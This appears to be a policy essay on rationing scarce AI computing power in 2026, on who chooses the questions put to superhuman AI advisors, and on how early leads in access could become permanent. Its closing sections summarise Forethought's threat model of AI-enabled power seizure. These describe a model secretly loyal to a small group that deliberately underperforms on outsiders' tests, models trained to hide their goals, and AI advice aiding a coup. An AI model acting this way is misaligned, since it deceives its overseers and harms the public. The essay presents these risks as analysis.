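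More chips are coming, but demand seems to be growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, grow about 10-fold. By May 2026, the hourly cost of renting a chip was up about 30% for the year. Epoch AI does not expect the shortage to price ordinary people out of AI, because they can switch to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's best models.

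### Rules for sharing computing power

| Rule | Who gains | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | People and firms with money | Reselling discounted plans; buying up capacity to keep it from rivals |
| Queue | People who can wait | Using software to hold many places in line |
| Quota | Light users | Opening extra accounts |
| Lottery | Everyone has the same chance, whatever their need | Entering many times |
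| Priority by mission | Organisations whose work officials or developers recognise as important | Describing ordinary work as urgent |
| Equal grants | People who could afford little otherwise | Inventing identities; buying other people's grants cheaply |
| Developer's research first | The developer, and perhaps its later customers | Calling commercial work research |

Charging high prices for scarce computing power helps pay for more chips. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the computing power. A tenant facing eviction may benefit more from an hour with the best model than the landlord would, and still be unable to outbid the landlord.

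Queues and quotas work differently for computing power than for most goods because unused capacity can't be saved for later. A developer can therefore give people generous allowances at quiet times, such as overnight, with very little effect on other users. This would help someone who can wait for a summary of a long report, but not someone who needs an answer before a hearing that morning.

Each week, the million chips in the example could give 1.2 billion people equal grants of 17 minutes, or give 14,000 lottery winners 1,000 copies each for a day. Equal grants would do more good if most people's questions are like HealthBench's, where a few thousand tokens provide nearly all the benefit. The lottery would do more for hard mathematics, but few winners would have a question that needed 1,000 copies, and most would presumably want to sell their prize.

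Ranking users by mission directs computing power to the work that whoever does the ranking considers most important, but that person then has to check that users don't use it for ordinary business.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed equal grants of computing power, called "universal basic compute". In a 2024 podcast quoted by TechSpot, he imagined that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025) reports that he suggested a "compute budget" in a February 2025 essay, to let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

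Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how large such a grant could be. At the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power and could have produced between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, each person's share would be worth between 60 cents and $28 a month.

If people could sell their grants of computing power, many who are short of money would, and much the same buyers would end up with it as under an ordinary market, although the sellers would have been paid. If they couldn't sell, much of it would go unused. Donation is more promising for groups, since a trade union with 86,000 members could pool one week's grants and run 1,000 copies of an AI system for a day on a question about its industry.

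By 2026 Altman had moved away from this idea. The commentator Weeks quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", and says an OpenAI policy paper in April proposed a public wealth fund. A share in such a fund might pay citizens well, but it would not entitle them to use a model when the developer has no capacity left to sell.

### How companies rationed in 2026

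In March Anthropic made the five-hour allowances on its free, Pro and Max plans run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is the working afternoon in much of Europe. An employee explained the change on social media after days of complaints. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan would be affected most, while only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan would notice much difference.

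Even so, paying customers were running into limits and outages in April, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some developers suspected less visible rationing, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic had quietly downgraded Opus 4.6. The accusations may have been wrong, but customers can't easily check them, because an AI company could save computing power by having a model think for less time, which would make its answers only slightly worse on average.

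Usage limits loosened when the supply of computing power grew. Anthropic rented all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It then doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, ended the tool's peak-hour cuts and raised the API limits for Opus models, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The deal also meant that no other developer could rent that data centre. Few companies can offer such deals, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

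Anthropic also used price to ration its newest models. Subscribers needed credits to use Fable 5, and faster answers from Fable 5.2 cost twice the standard rate.

OpenAI repeatedly changed its usage limits. It removed a five-hour cap for Plus subscribers during the summer and restored it in late August, as The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026) describes. Users complained less about having limits than about being unable to plan around them. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran the company's coding tool Codex, sometimes refilled everyone's allowance when users begged for it online. This helped only people who had already used up their allowance, so the heaviest users gained most.

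The refills stopped in the autumn. According to *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex on 31 October and began measuring use of both in tokens. In November it banned accounts that were shared or had been bought through countries with lower prices. 梁 estimates that a $200 plan had provided about $10,000 worth of use at API prices, which explains why people resold access. Parekh's figures imply about $2,500 of use a month, but even that would leave a reseller plenty of room to profit.

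Developers also compete with their own customers for computing power. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 were $4.1 billion for training models and about $2.7 billion for serving users, which puts the users' share at 40%. The two estimates rely on different documents, so accounting differences may explain part of the apparent fall. If customers get a third, moving a tenth of the total from research to them would increase their supply by 30%.

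Developers have reasons not to spend most of their computing power on customers. An essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website argues that a company that does so is more or less declaring that AI progress has stalled, because it no longer thinks larger models are worth training. The essay estimates that about a quarter of OpenAI's computing power went to customers in 2024 and that probably half or more does now.

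Governments did more to reserve early access to models than to reserve computing power, and American security agencies were short of places to put the newest chips. In a serious shortage of computing power, these agencies could still get priority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government require companies to fill its defence orders before those of other customers.

### Penicillin in wartime America

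The United States had to ration penicillin when it began making the new drug during the Second World War. In the winter of 1942, American manufacturers produced only enough to treat about 50 patients, according to Time's *Medicine: 20th Century Seer*. The War Production Board put a committee of the National Research Council, led by the Boston doctor Chester Keefer, in charge of rationing. The armed forces came first, partly because the drug worked especially well on infected battle wounds.

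By June 1943 the committee could spare some penicillin for 22 groups of doctors, who tried it on a small number of civilians. For other civilians, the main criterion was whether the drug had already proved effective against the patient's disease. Time's *Medicine: Rush on Penicillin* describes Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago who wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt asking that the army send her some. She got none because the infection had reached her heart and doctors believed the drug could not save her.

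A medical criterion ignores wealth and connections, and in Barker's case a letter to the president's wife made no difference. But doctors cannot find out whether a drug works against a disease if nobody with that disease receives it. The trials by the 22 groups therefore helped more people than the few they treated. A committee that reserved a superhuman advisor for proven uses would also need to set aside some computing power for trying new ones.

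The officials in charge told the public little. According to *Penicillin and the American Public*, A. N. Richards, who led the government's wartime medical research, thought it cruel to raise hopes for a drug that was going to the military. Keefer thought journalists misrepresented the committee's policy and made allocation harder. Both may have been right, but the secrecy made it harder for a patient's family to know whether the committee was applying its rule fairly.

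American penicillin production then grew more than 300-fold in two years, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. Manufacturers learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface, and researchers found more productive strains, one of them on a cantaloupe. During 1944, Time reported a prediction that there would be enough for unrestricted civilian use in about six months. By December the War Production Board had a Civilian Penicillin Distribution Unit. *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin* (Keefer, 1944), a four-page guide written for the unit, set out which diseases to treat and with what doses. The government lifted the remaining restrictions in March 1945, before the war ended.

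### When the scarce good helps to make more of itself

A developer can use computing power for research that lets the same chips do more, whereas giving penicillin to soldiers did not make the factories more productive. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of a given amount of experimental computing power as the best human expert on each task, which for this kind of work is a little like having 2.3 times as many chips. Having the earlier Opus 5 think more raised its average performance only slightly.

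This gives developers an argument for serving themselves first that the wartime army did not have. Suppose two developers each start with 100 units of computing power. The first gives all of it to customers, and its capacity doubles every year as it buys chips. The second gives customers 30% and uses the rest for research that makes its capacity triple every year. After two years, the first gives its customers 400 units and the second 270. After three years the figures are 800 and 810, and from then on the second developer's customers get more.

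It is uncertain whether research pays off like this, and customers have to wait three years to find out. In the third year, the developer could make the same argument again, promising still more to customers who waited until the sixth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not. A company that believes this will be reluctant to shift computing power from research to customers while its competitors keep theirs on research.

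Developers can't neglect customers entirely, because the money for chips comes from sales and from investors who want to see sales. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. But the need to pay for chips only requires the company to serve the customers who bring in the most money.

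The army needed only enough penicillin to treat its wounded soldiers, so once factories produced more than that, the rest could go to civilians. AI research has no comparable limit on the computing power it can use, since a developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments. Customers would get more computing power from additional chips only if the developer, or someone with power over it, decided that they should.

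## Who chooses the questions put to the first superhuman advisors

While few people have the access and computing power to use a superhuman advisor, the questions they ask also determine, often unintentionally, which of the world's problems get its attention. Political scientists have long studied a similar kind of influence in councils and parliaments. They call it agenda-setting, which means choosing which questions or options a group considers, and in what order.

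### Questions that never come up

If a town council never votes on the smoke from the town's largest employer, a researcher who measures power by counting who wins the council's votes would find no sign of the employer's influence, even though it might be the strongest in the town. Some political scientists therefore argued in the 1960s that people also exercise power when they confine debate to "safe" issues. Bachrach and Baratz called the result a "nondecision". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticised the term for confusing issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda with issues that a community's ordinary habits and assumptions leave out unintentionally.

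A question may never reach an AI advisor because someone forbids it or because nobody with access thinks to ask it. A chief executive could forbid staff to ask about the company's safety record, or the staff might never think to ask why rural clinics in another country keep losing their nurses. The advisor's logs would show neither question, because they contain only what people typed. A ban would leave other traces, such as a memo or a refused request, and a court could order the company to lift it. The clinics would have no ban to challenge, so their problem would probably get attention only once someone who cared about it could use the advisor.

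### One offer, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled votes in which only a "setter" can make a proposal, and voters must accept or reject it. Local budget referendums work this way when officials propose a budget and an existing spending level applies if voters reject it.

Suppose a line measures changes in a town's budget, in millions, with today's level at 0. The deciding voter, whose vote tips the majority, wants an increase of 4, and the setter wants 10. The voter dislikes an option more the further it is from 4 in either direction. Since 0 and 8 are both 4 away from the voter's ideal, the voter will accept any change from 0 to 8, assuming, as these examples do, that an indifferent voter accepts. The setter proposes 8 and wins a free and honest vote, which leaves the voter no better off than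 before.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the vote fails, which Romer and Rosenthal call the reversion point. They discussed its importance again in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

| Budget change if the vote fails | Setter's best move | Result | Result if anyone may make proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Offer 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | Offer 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Offer 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | Offer nothing | 7 | 4 |

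A bad fallback gives the setter more power. If rejection means a cut of 2, the voter will accept everything the setter wants. People who face a fast-moving crisis without good advice of their own are in a similar position, because doing nothing would be so harmful that they will accept a lot.

In the bottom row, the voter wants 4 and would accept anything between 1 and 7. The setter prefers the present 7 to all of those, so the setter proposes nothing and there is no vote. The setter model can therefore explain some nondecisions without any conspiracy or threat.

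If anyone may make proposals, the result moves to the voter's ideal, 4, because any other offer loses to one nearer the ideal. But someone has to find the better proposal first. If the best option outsiders can find is 1, which is 3 away from the ideal, the setter can get at most 7. If they find an option at 3, the setter can get at most 5. An outside group with a weaker advisor can therefore undo most of the setter's advantage by finding one decent alternative.

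### The order of votes

A setter has even more power when a group votes several times. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cath are dividing £100 by majority vote. They start with £33 for Ann, £33 for Ben and £34 for Cath, and Ann decides what comes to a vote. She first proposes £50 each for herself and Ben and nothing for Cath, and Ben votes with her. Then she proposes £99 for herself, nothing for Ben and £1 for Cath. Cath has nothing to lose by then, so she votes with Ann. After two majority votes, Ann has almost all the money, and Ben and Cath are much worse off than at the start.

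The general result comes from McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). According to the explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, it applies when no option is stable, meaning that a majority always prefers some other option. A chain of majority votes can then run through the whole range of policies. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that such a chain joins almost any two options under fairly weak assumptions. The agenda setter can even lead voters to an option that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

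Ann's plan works only if Ben doesn't foresee the second vote. If he did, he would vote against her first proposal and keep his £33. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) summarises earlier theory as giving an agenda setter near-dictatorial influence over people who vote for whatever they prefer at the time, and much less over people who plan ahead. The article then considers all the types of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, and finds that the setter has more influence as a result, even over voters who plan ahead.

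Other work suggests that real setters have less freedom than Ann. Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The example is an easy case for the setter because three selfish people dividing money have no middle position to pull them back. Rules can also limit the setter's freedom. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one aspect of a policy at a time. If a council votes separately on spending for buses and parks, the middle voter on each subject usually wins, and the order of the votes matters much less.

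### What an advisor adds

A setter without an advisor has to guess what voters will accept. Suppose the setter knows only that the deciding voter wants either 3 or 5, with equal chances, and that today's level is again 0. A voter who wants 3 will accept anything up to 6, and one who wants 5 will accept anything up to 10. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, while an offer of 6 always succeeds, so the setter offers 6. An advisor that could tell which kind of voter it was, perhaps from past votes and public statements, would let the setter offer 6 to the first kind and 10 to the second, and get 8 on average. The voter who wants 5 would be worse off, getting 10 instead of 6.

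A setter can get some of this information by trial and error, and Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 paper also considers how a setter can exploit a sequence of elections. In this example, a setter with two tries could offer 10 and, if that failed, 6. The average result would also be 8, unless the voter who wants 5 sees the plan, rejects 10 and waits for 6. An advisor would help the voter here as much as it would help the setter.

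An advisor could also search for agendas that no person would find. Twelve proposals can come to a vote in about 479 million different orders. A human strategist might consider a few dozen, while a superhuman advisor could test far more by predicting how each legislator would vote. It could also suggest the wording most likely to win over each legislator.

Privacy makes these abilities more valuable. Human strategists talk to journalists, change jobs and sometimes refuse to help. If an AI advisor runs on the holder's own computers and reports to no one else, the other side might never learn that the holder asked for a plan.

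### Four separate powers

Control over an advisor consists of the powers to ask questions, hear the answers, ask follow-ups, and decide what to publish. Different people can hold these powers. For instance, a government might invite the public to submit questions but read the answers in private and publish only a summary.

Whoever chooses the questions put to an advisor also decides what counts as a problem. A transport ministry might ask how to reduce delays on a motorway, while people in the villages beside it would ask how to reduce the traffic. The ministry could ask the advisor which question matters more, but someone would still have to decide to ask that. Similarly, an advisor can't advise on who should have access until someone already has it.

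Follow-up questions let people test an answer. An advisor's recommendation to close the smaller of two hospitals might depend on an assumption about how far patients are willing to travel. A doctor at that hospital who could question the advisor might find the assumption in a few minutes. With only the final report, she would have to work it out from the text.

Publishing every question matters because someone with access can ask the same question many times. Suppose an honest advisor supports a doubtful policy under one in ten reasonable wordings of the question. If a minister's staff try 20 wordings, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a favourable answer, they have an 88% chance of getting at least one. The minister can then publish that answer with the exact wording that produced it. The published exchange would be genuine, but the public would have no way of knowing about the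 other 19 wordings.

### OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said the pace had surprised its mathematicians and that they were discussing how best to tell the rest of the field.

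OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI takes no payment from AI companies and has no power over their decisions.

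The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. The survey concerned a case in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. After such an announcement, a mathematician might spend weeks on a problem without knowing that a machine had already solved it.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Since the companies might continue anyway, it also recommends rules for publication. For each result, a company should give the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The last rule would help prevent the kind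 of selection the minister used, because readers would see the failures as well.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). If each family counts as one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

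If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the whole exercise took the equivalent of about 12,000 hours. That is a lot for one person but little for a university system or a national research agency. So the main obstacle for other mathematicians was lack of access to the model, even if they could have paid for the computing. They could not choose different problems for it or ask why it had taken a particular step in a proof.

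OpenAI also decided how to publish. AGMAI had recommended repositories that no AI company controls, but OpenAI put the papers in its own public repository. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on AGMAI's advice and is still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. OpenAI kept every earlier version public and promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results. According to Constantin, it also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

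These are substantial concessions for a company that had no obligation to make them, but they left the choice of problems with OpenAI, and AGMAI warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Capucci (2026) welcomed the recommendations and concluded from them that AI companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

Mathematics is one of the easier cases, because anyone who understands a published proof can check it without access to the model. Many of the papers also came with versions that a computer can check. A government that published its advisor's recommendation on a treaty could not offer a comparable check, because the recommendation would depend on predictions about other countries and on whose interests the advisor weighed most.

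Even in mathematics, whoever chooses the problems affects what other people do next. A doctoral student may suddenly lose a thesis topic, and a subject that OpenAI's model did not touch may look neglected or like a safe place to work. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems unfairly, but another group with the same model could have produced a quite different set of results.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

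Anthropic had been open about its early work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

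On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

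The NSA also influenced what the companies could ask next. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays The New York Times' account that the agency wanted the two companies to limit further research to a small team coordinating closely with it.

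*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such work. They say Anthropic has been waiting since October and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

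The table compares who held each power in the two cases, going by these reports.

| Power | Mathematics | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, until they paused |
| Hearing the answer first | OpenAI | The companies, then the US government |
| Asking the follow-up | OpenAI | If the NSA gets its way, a small team that coordinates with it |
| Deciding what to publish | OpenAI, with advice from mathematicians | The companies, in consultation with the government |

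The case for secrecy is much stronger in cryptography. A thief could use a published attack against any bank that had not yet changed its systems. The public also did not need to know the method to protect itself, because the right response was to adopt the post-quantum standards either way. According to VandeHei, the findings led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. On a podcast, Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

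The arrangement also has drawbacks. Learning of a weakness first would worsen the NSA's conflict of interest, because the agency could exploit the flaw before other countries repaired it. The pause also stops questions that would help defenders, such as which systems to replace first and how much computing an attack would need. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, a two-month pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

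Reuters' other source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own work, including the answers to questions they had asked.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The joint statement supports his view, since two companies found weaknesses separately. A few months of secrecy may still be enough for the most important systems to switch, but it leaves defenders elsewhere with less information. A foreign bank knows it should hurry, but it can't judge how much to spend on doing so because it doesn't know how serious the weakness is.

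The proposed rules would reach further than earlier ones. The government has often required clearances for private employees on sensitive government projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science, according to Reuters. In the 1990s it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption but eventually failed. If officials got a first look at every significant AI finding in cryptography, they could argue for the same right in other fields with military uses. A superhuman advisor would produce significant findings in many of those fields.

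### What limits the power to ask

Voting models assume fixed rules, but people can change rules they dislike. The mathematicians whom OpenAI approached did this when they formed their own group instead of joining the company's board. Ben and Cath could do the same by taking the agenda away from Ann or agreeing never to vote with her again. But they would first have to notice what she had done, and she needed only two votes. Someone who used an advisor to plan a longer, less obvious sequence of votes might finish before anyone objected.

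An honest advisor might also raise matters that its user had not asked about. This would help most when the user had not known to ask. Staff planning a new bus timetable might learn from the advisor that night-shift workers would lose their only way home, and change the timetable. It would help much less if the user wanted to keep the matter quiet. Suppose the setter in the budget example asks for the largest increase the voter will accept, and the advisor answers 8 but adds that the voter would much prefer 4. The setter may already know that, and the voter never hears it.

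Designers could build an advisor that refuses to plan such an offer, or that helps only if the voter can see the alternatives. Either way, the designers would be setting part of the agenda themselves. They would have to decide, for example, whether ordinary bargaining counts as manipulation, and a union preparing for pay talks might reasonably disagree with their answer.

Rival advisors limit the setter more reliably, because the voter benefits from each better alternative that someone else finds. A public model a few months behind the best one may be good enough to find an alternative at 3 in the budget example, and so limit the setter to 5. It would help less in a contest where only the winner gets anything, such as a race to solve a problem first. A rival also doesn't help if it can't work on the question. The reported pauses in cryptography covered three competing companies, so a customer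 could not get the answer by switching between them.

The holder may also ignore the advice, which sometimes benefits everyone else. If the setter distrusts the advisor's estimate and offers 6 instead of 8, a voter who wants 4 is better off. But if a minister learns that a dam is unsafe and does nothing, the secrecy harms the people living below it more than the minister's indifference does. They need to see the answer while they still have time to move, even if someone else asked the question.

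## How an early lead in access could become permanent

Most leads in access end when other people get a model as good as the one the first users had. The public could buy a Mythos-class model about two months after Project Glasswing's first partners got theirs. A lead could last much longer if the people who hold it can use it to stay ahead, for example by building the next model sooner or by influencing the rules on who gets access.

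### Path dependence

A process is path dependent when early events, even small ones, have a lasting effect on its outcome. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how this can happen when two technologies compete for users and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He argued that each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely, because switching to another path becomes harder.

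A version of Arthur's model shows how a head start can make a permanent lead more likely. Suppose hospitals choose one at a time between AI advisors from two companies, A and B. Half of them value A's advisor at 10 and B's at 6, and the other half the reverse. Each hospital that has already chosen a company adds 0.1 to the value of that company's advisor, because more staff know how to use it and more software works with it. Once A has over 40 more hospitals than B, even a hospital that prefers B will choose A, and A's lead can only grow. If the two kinds of hospital choose in random order, one company eventually gets that far ahead, and each is equally likely to do so. But if A starts with 20 hospitals because it could sell first, its chance rises to about 74%.

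Pierson, following Arthur, lists four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning from experience, benefits from using what others use, and expectations that lead people to back the likely winner. Set-up costs are high in AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Learning matters even more in AI than in most industries, since a model can do some of the research for its successor. Expectations probably matter too, because developers depend on investors to pay for chips.

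The benefits of using what others use are weaker. Unlike a telephone, a model is useful even to its only customer. Popularity can even make a service worse for a while. According to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026), Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because demand was straining its computing power. In Arthur's model, technologies that become less attractive as more people use them end up sharing the market.

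Pierson thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, partly because people in authority can change the rules in their own favour. An official list of approved customers is therefore more likely to last than a hospital's choice of supplier.

### Five ways to stay ahead

A developer that uses its best model to build the next one gains more if its new methods don't spread to competitors. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A follower that learns those methods can match a year-old model with about a third of the computing its developer used. Human researchers spread methods by publishing papers, talking to friends and changing jobs. AI systems that work only for one company do none of this, so automating research could slow the followers as well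 as speed up the leader.

The company with the best model can also use the revenue from it to rent more chips and train a better one. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, which few companies can afford. But the company with the best model does not necessarily have the most chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies, some of which, including Google, sell competing models. Those companies can use profits from advertising or cloud services to keep competing even if their models fall behind.

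A leading developer can also try to influence the rules, and Forethought warns that it might lobby for restrictions on competitors. It is hard for outsiders to recognize such lobbying as self-interested, because a company that sincerely fears dangerous models might ask for the same licence requirement as one that wants to keep out rivals. Large developers already hear more from officials than small ones do. In August 2026, for example, officials explained their unpublished testing framework mainly to the biggest companies. A developer with a superhuman advisor could also use it to plan which proposals reach legislators, and in what order.

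Customers can become dependent on one supplier. If a ministry builds its records system around one model and would need 18 months to replace it, the supplier could raise its prices, or a government with power over the supplier could threaten to cut the ministry off. People tend to react against this kind of dependence once they notice it, as they did in Europe and Britain after the US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, but the reaction helps only if there is an alternative. Forethought worries that a company far ahead of the rest could become the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation skilled enough to check it.

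Precedent can also entrench an early lead, though less visibly, because officials who need an arrangement in a hurry usually copy the last one. By September 2026, a senior US official was saying that the policy for every new frontier model was for American agencies to test it before British agencies did. But the executive order behind early testing was less than four months old and described that testing as voluntary. Precedents are still easy to break while little depends on them. The Commerce Department, for example, lifted its June export controls after 18 days.

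### When growth is faster than exponential

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small head start could become overwhelming. In the model, E(t) = e^(t^n) is how much a company or country can do at time t. If n is 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If n is 2, the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose two parties follow the same curve, but one started 1 unit of time earlier. With n = 1, the leader has e^(t+1) and the follower has e^t, so the leader always has e, or about 2.7, times the follower's capability. With n = 2, the ratio is e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1), which keeps growing.

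| Time since the follower started | Leader's advantage, n = 1 | Leader's advantage, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times |

In the last column, the follower reaches every milestone exactly one unit after the leader, but the leader's advantage grows because each unit contains more progress than the one before. The column uses the formula for models used only inside a company, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. To hold the leader's advantage at 20 times when t = 2, the follower would have to cut its delay from 1 unit to about 0.55. If the unit is a year, that is a cut from 12 months to under seven.

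The model leaves out two things that would help the follower. One is copying, which lets the follower skip some of the work the leader had to do. The other is a limit on growth, such as a shortage of power or chips. If both parties eventually reach the same limit, the follower gets there one unit of time later and the leader's advantage disappears, unless the leader has used the time to stop the follower.

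### From exclusive access to seizing power

Forethought describes how a leader might make its advantage permanent. The number of frontier projects would probably shrink first, because costs are rising and the first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Governments might also merge projects for security, as a US congressional commission proposed when it called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Such a merger could create a lead of many years.

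Access would also narrow inside each project. Many employees can now use versions of the AI systems with few safeguards, but companies will probably restrict these versions as they become more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would improve productivity or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. AI systems would also replace many of the researchers who need access today. Senior people can direct computing power to their own projects, and in the extreme case one person could command millions of superhuman AI systems.

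A small group with automated research could develop stronger models without the rest of the world knowing. It might even build a model that is secretly loyal to the group and deliberately does badly on outsiders' tests. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, but that doing this to a prominent model in 2025 would have taken too much work to keep secret.

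So far, companies have not been very good at hiding their models. More than two dozen people told reporters about the unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. But if AI systems did most of the work, there would be fewer people to leak information and fewer for evaluators to interview.

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, because soldiers must follow orders and civil servants must keep the state running. In Forethought's account, exclusive access to the most capable AI reduces that need in three ways. A group could use AI to develop weapons without employing engineers who might alert the authorities. It could hack autonomous weapons that the army already uses. Or it could attempt a more conventional takeover, with far better help from AI on political strategy, propaganda and weaknesses in the constitution.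 The group might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

The first two ways need technology well beyond anything available in 2026. The third depends mainly on advice, so it could become possible earlier. It is also the hardest to prove, because a president who uses an advisor to find a legal way to postpone an election may look much like one with clever lawyers. Exclusivity matters so much to the argument because opponents with equally good advice could spot the plan and challenge it. Forethought thinks the risk would be greatest with a single dominant project, but still serious with several similar companies.

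### How far behind the followers are

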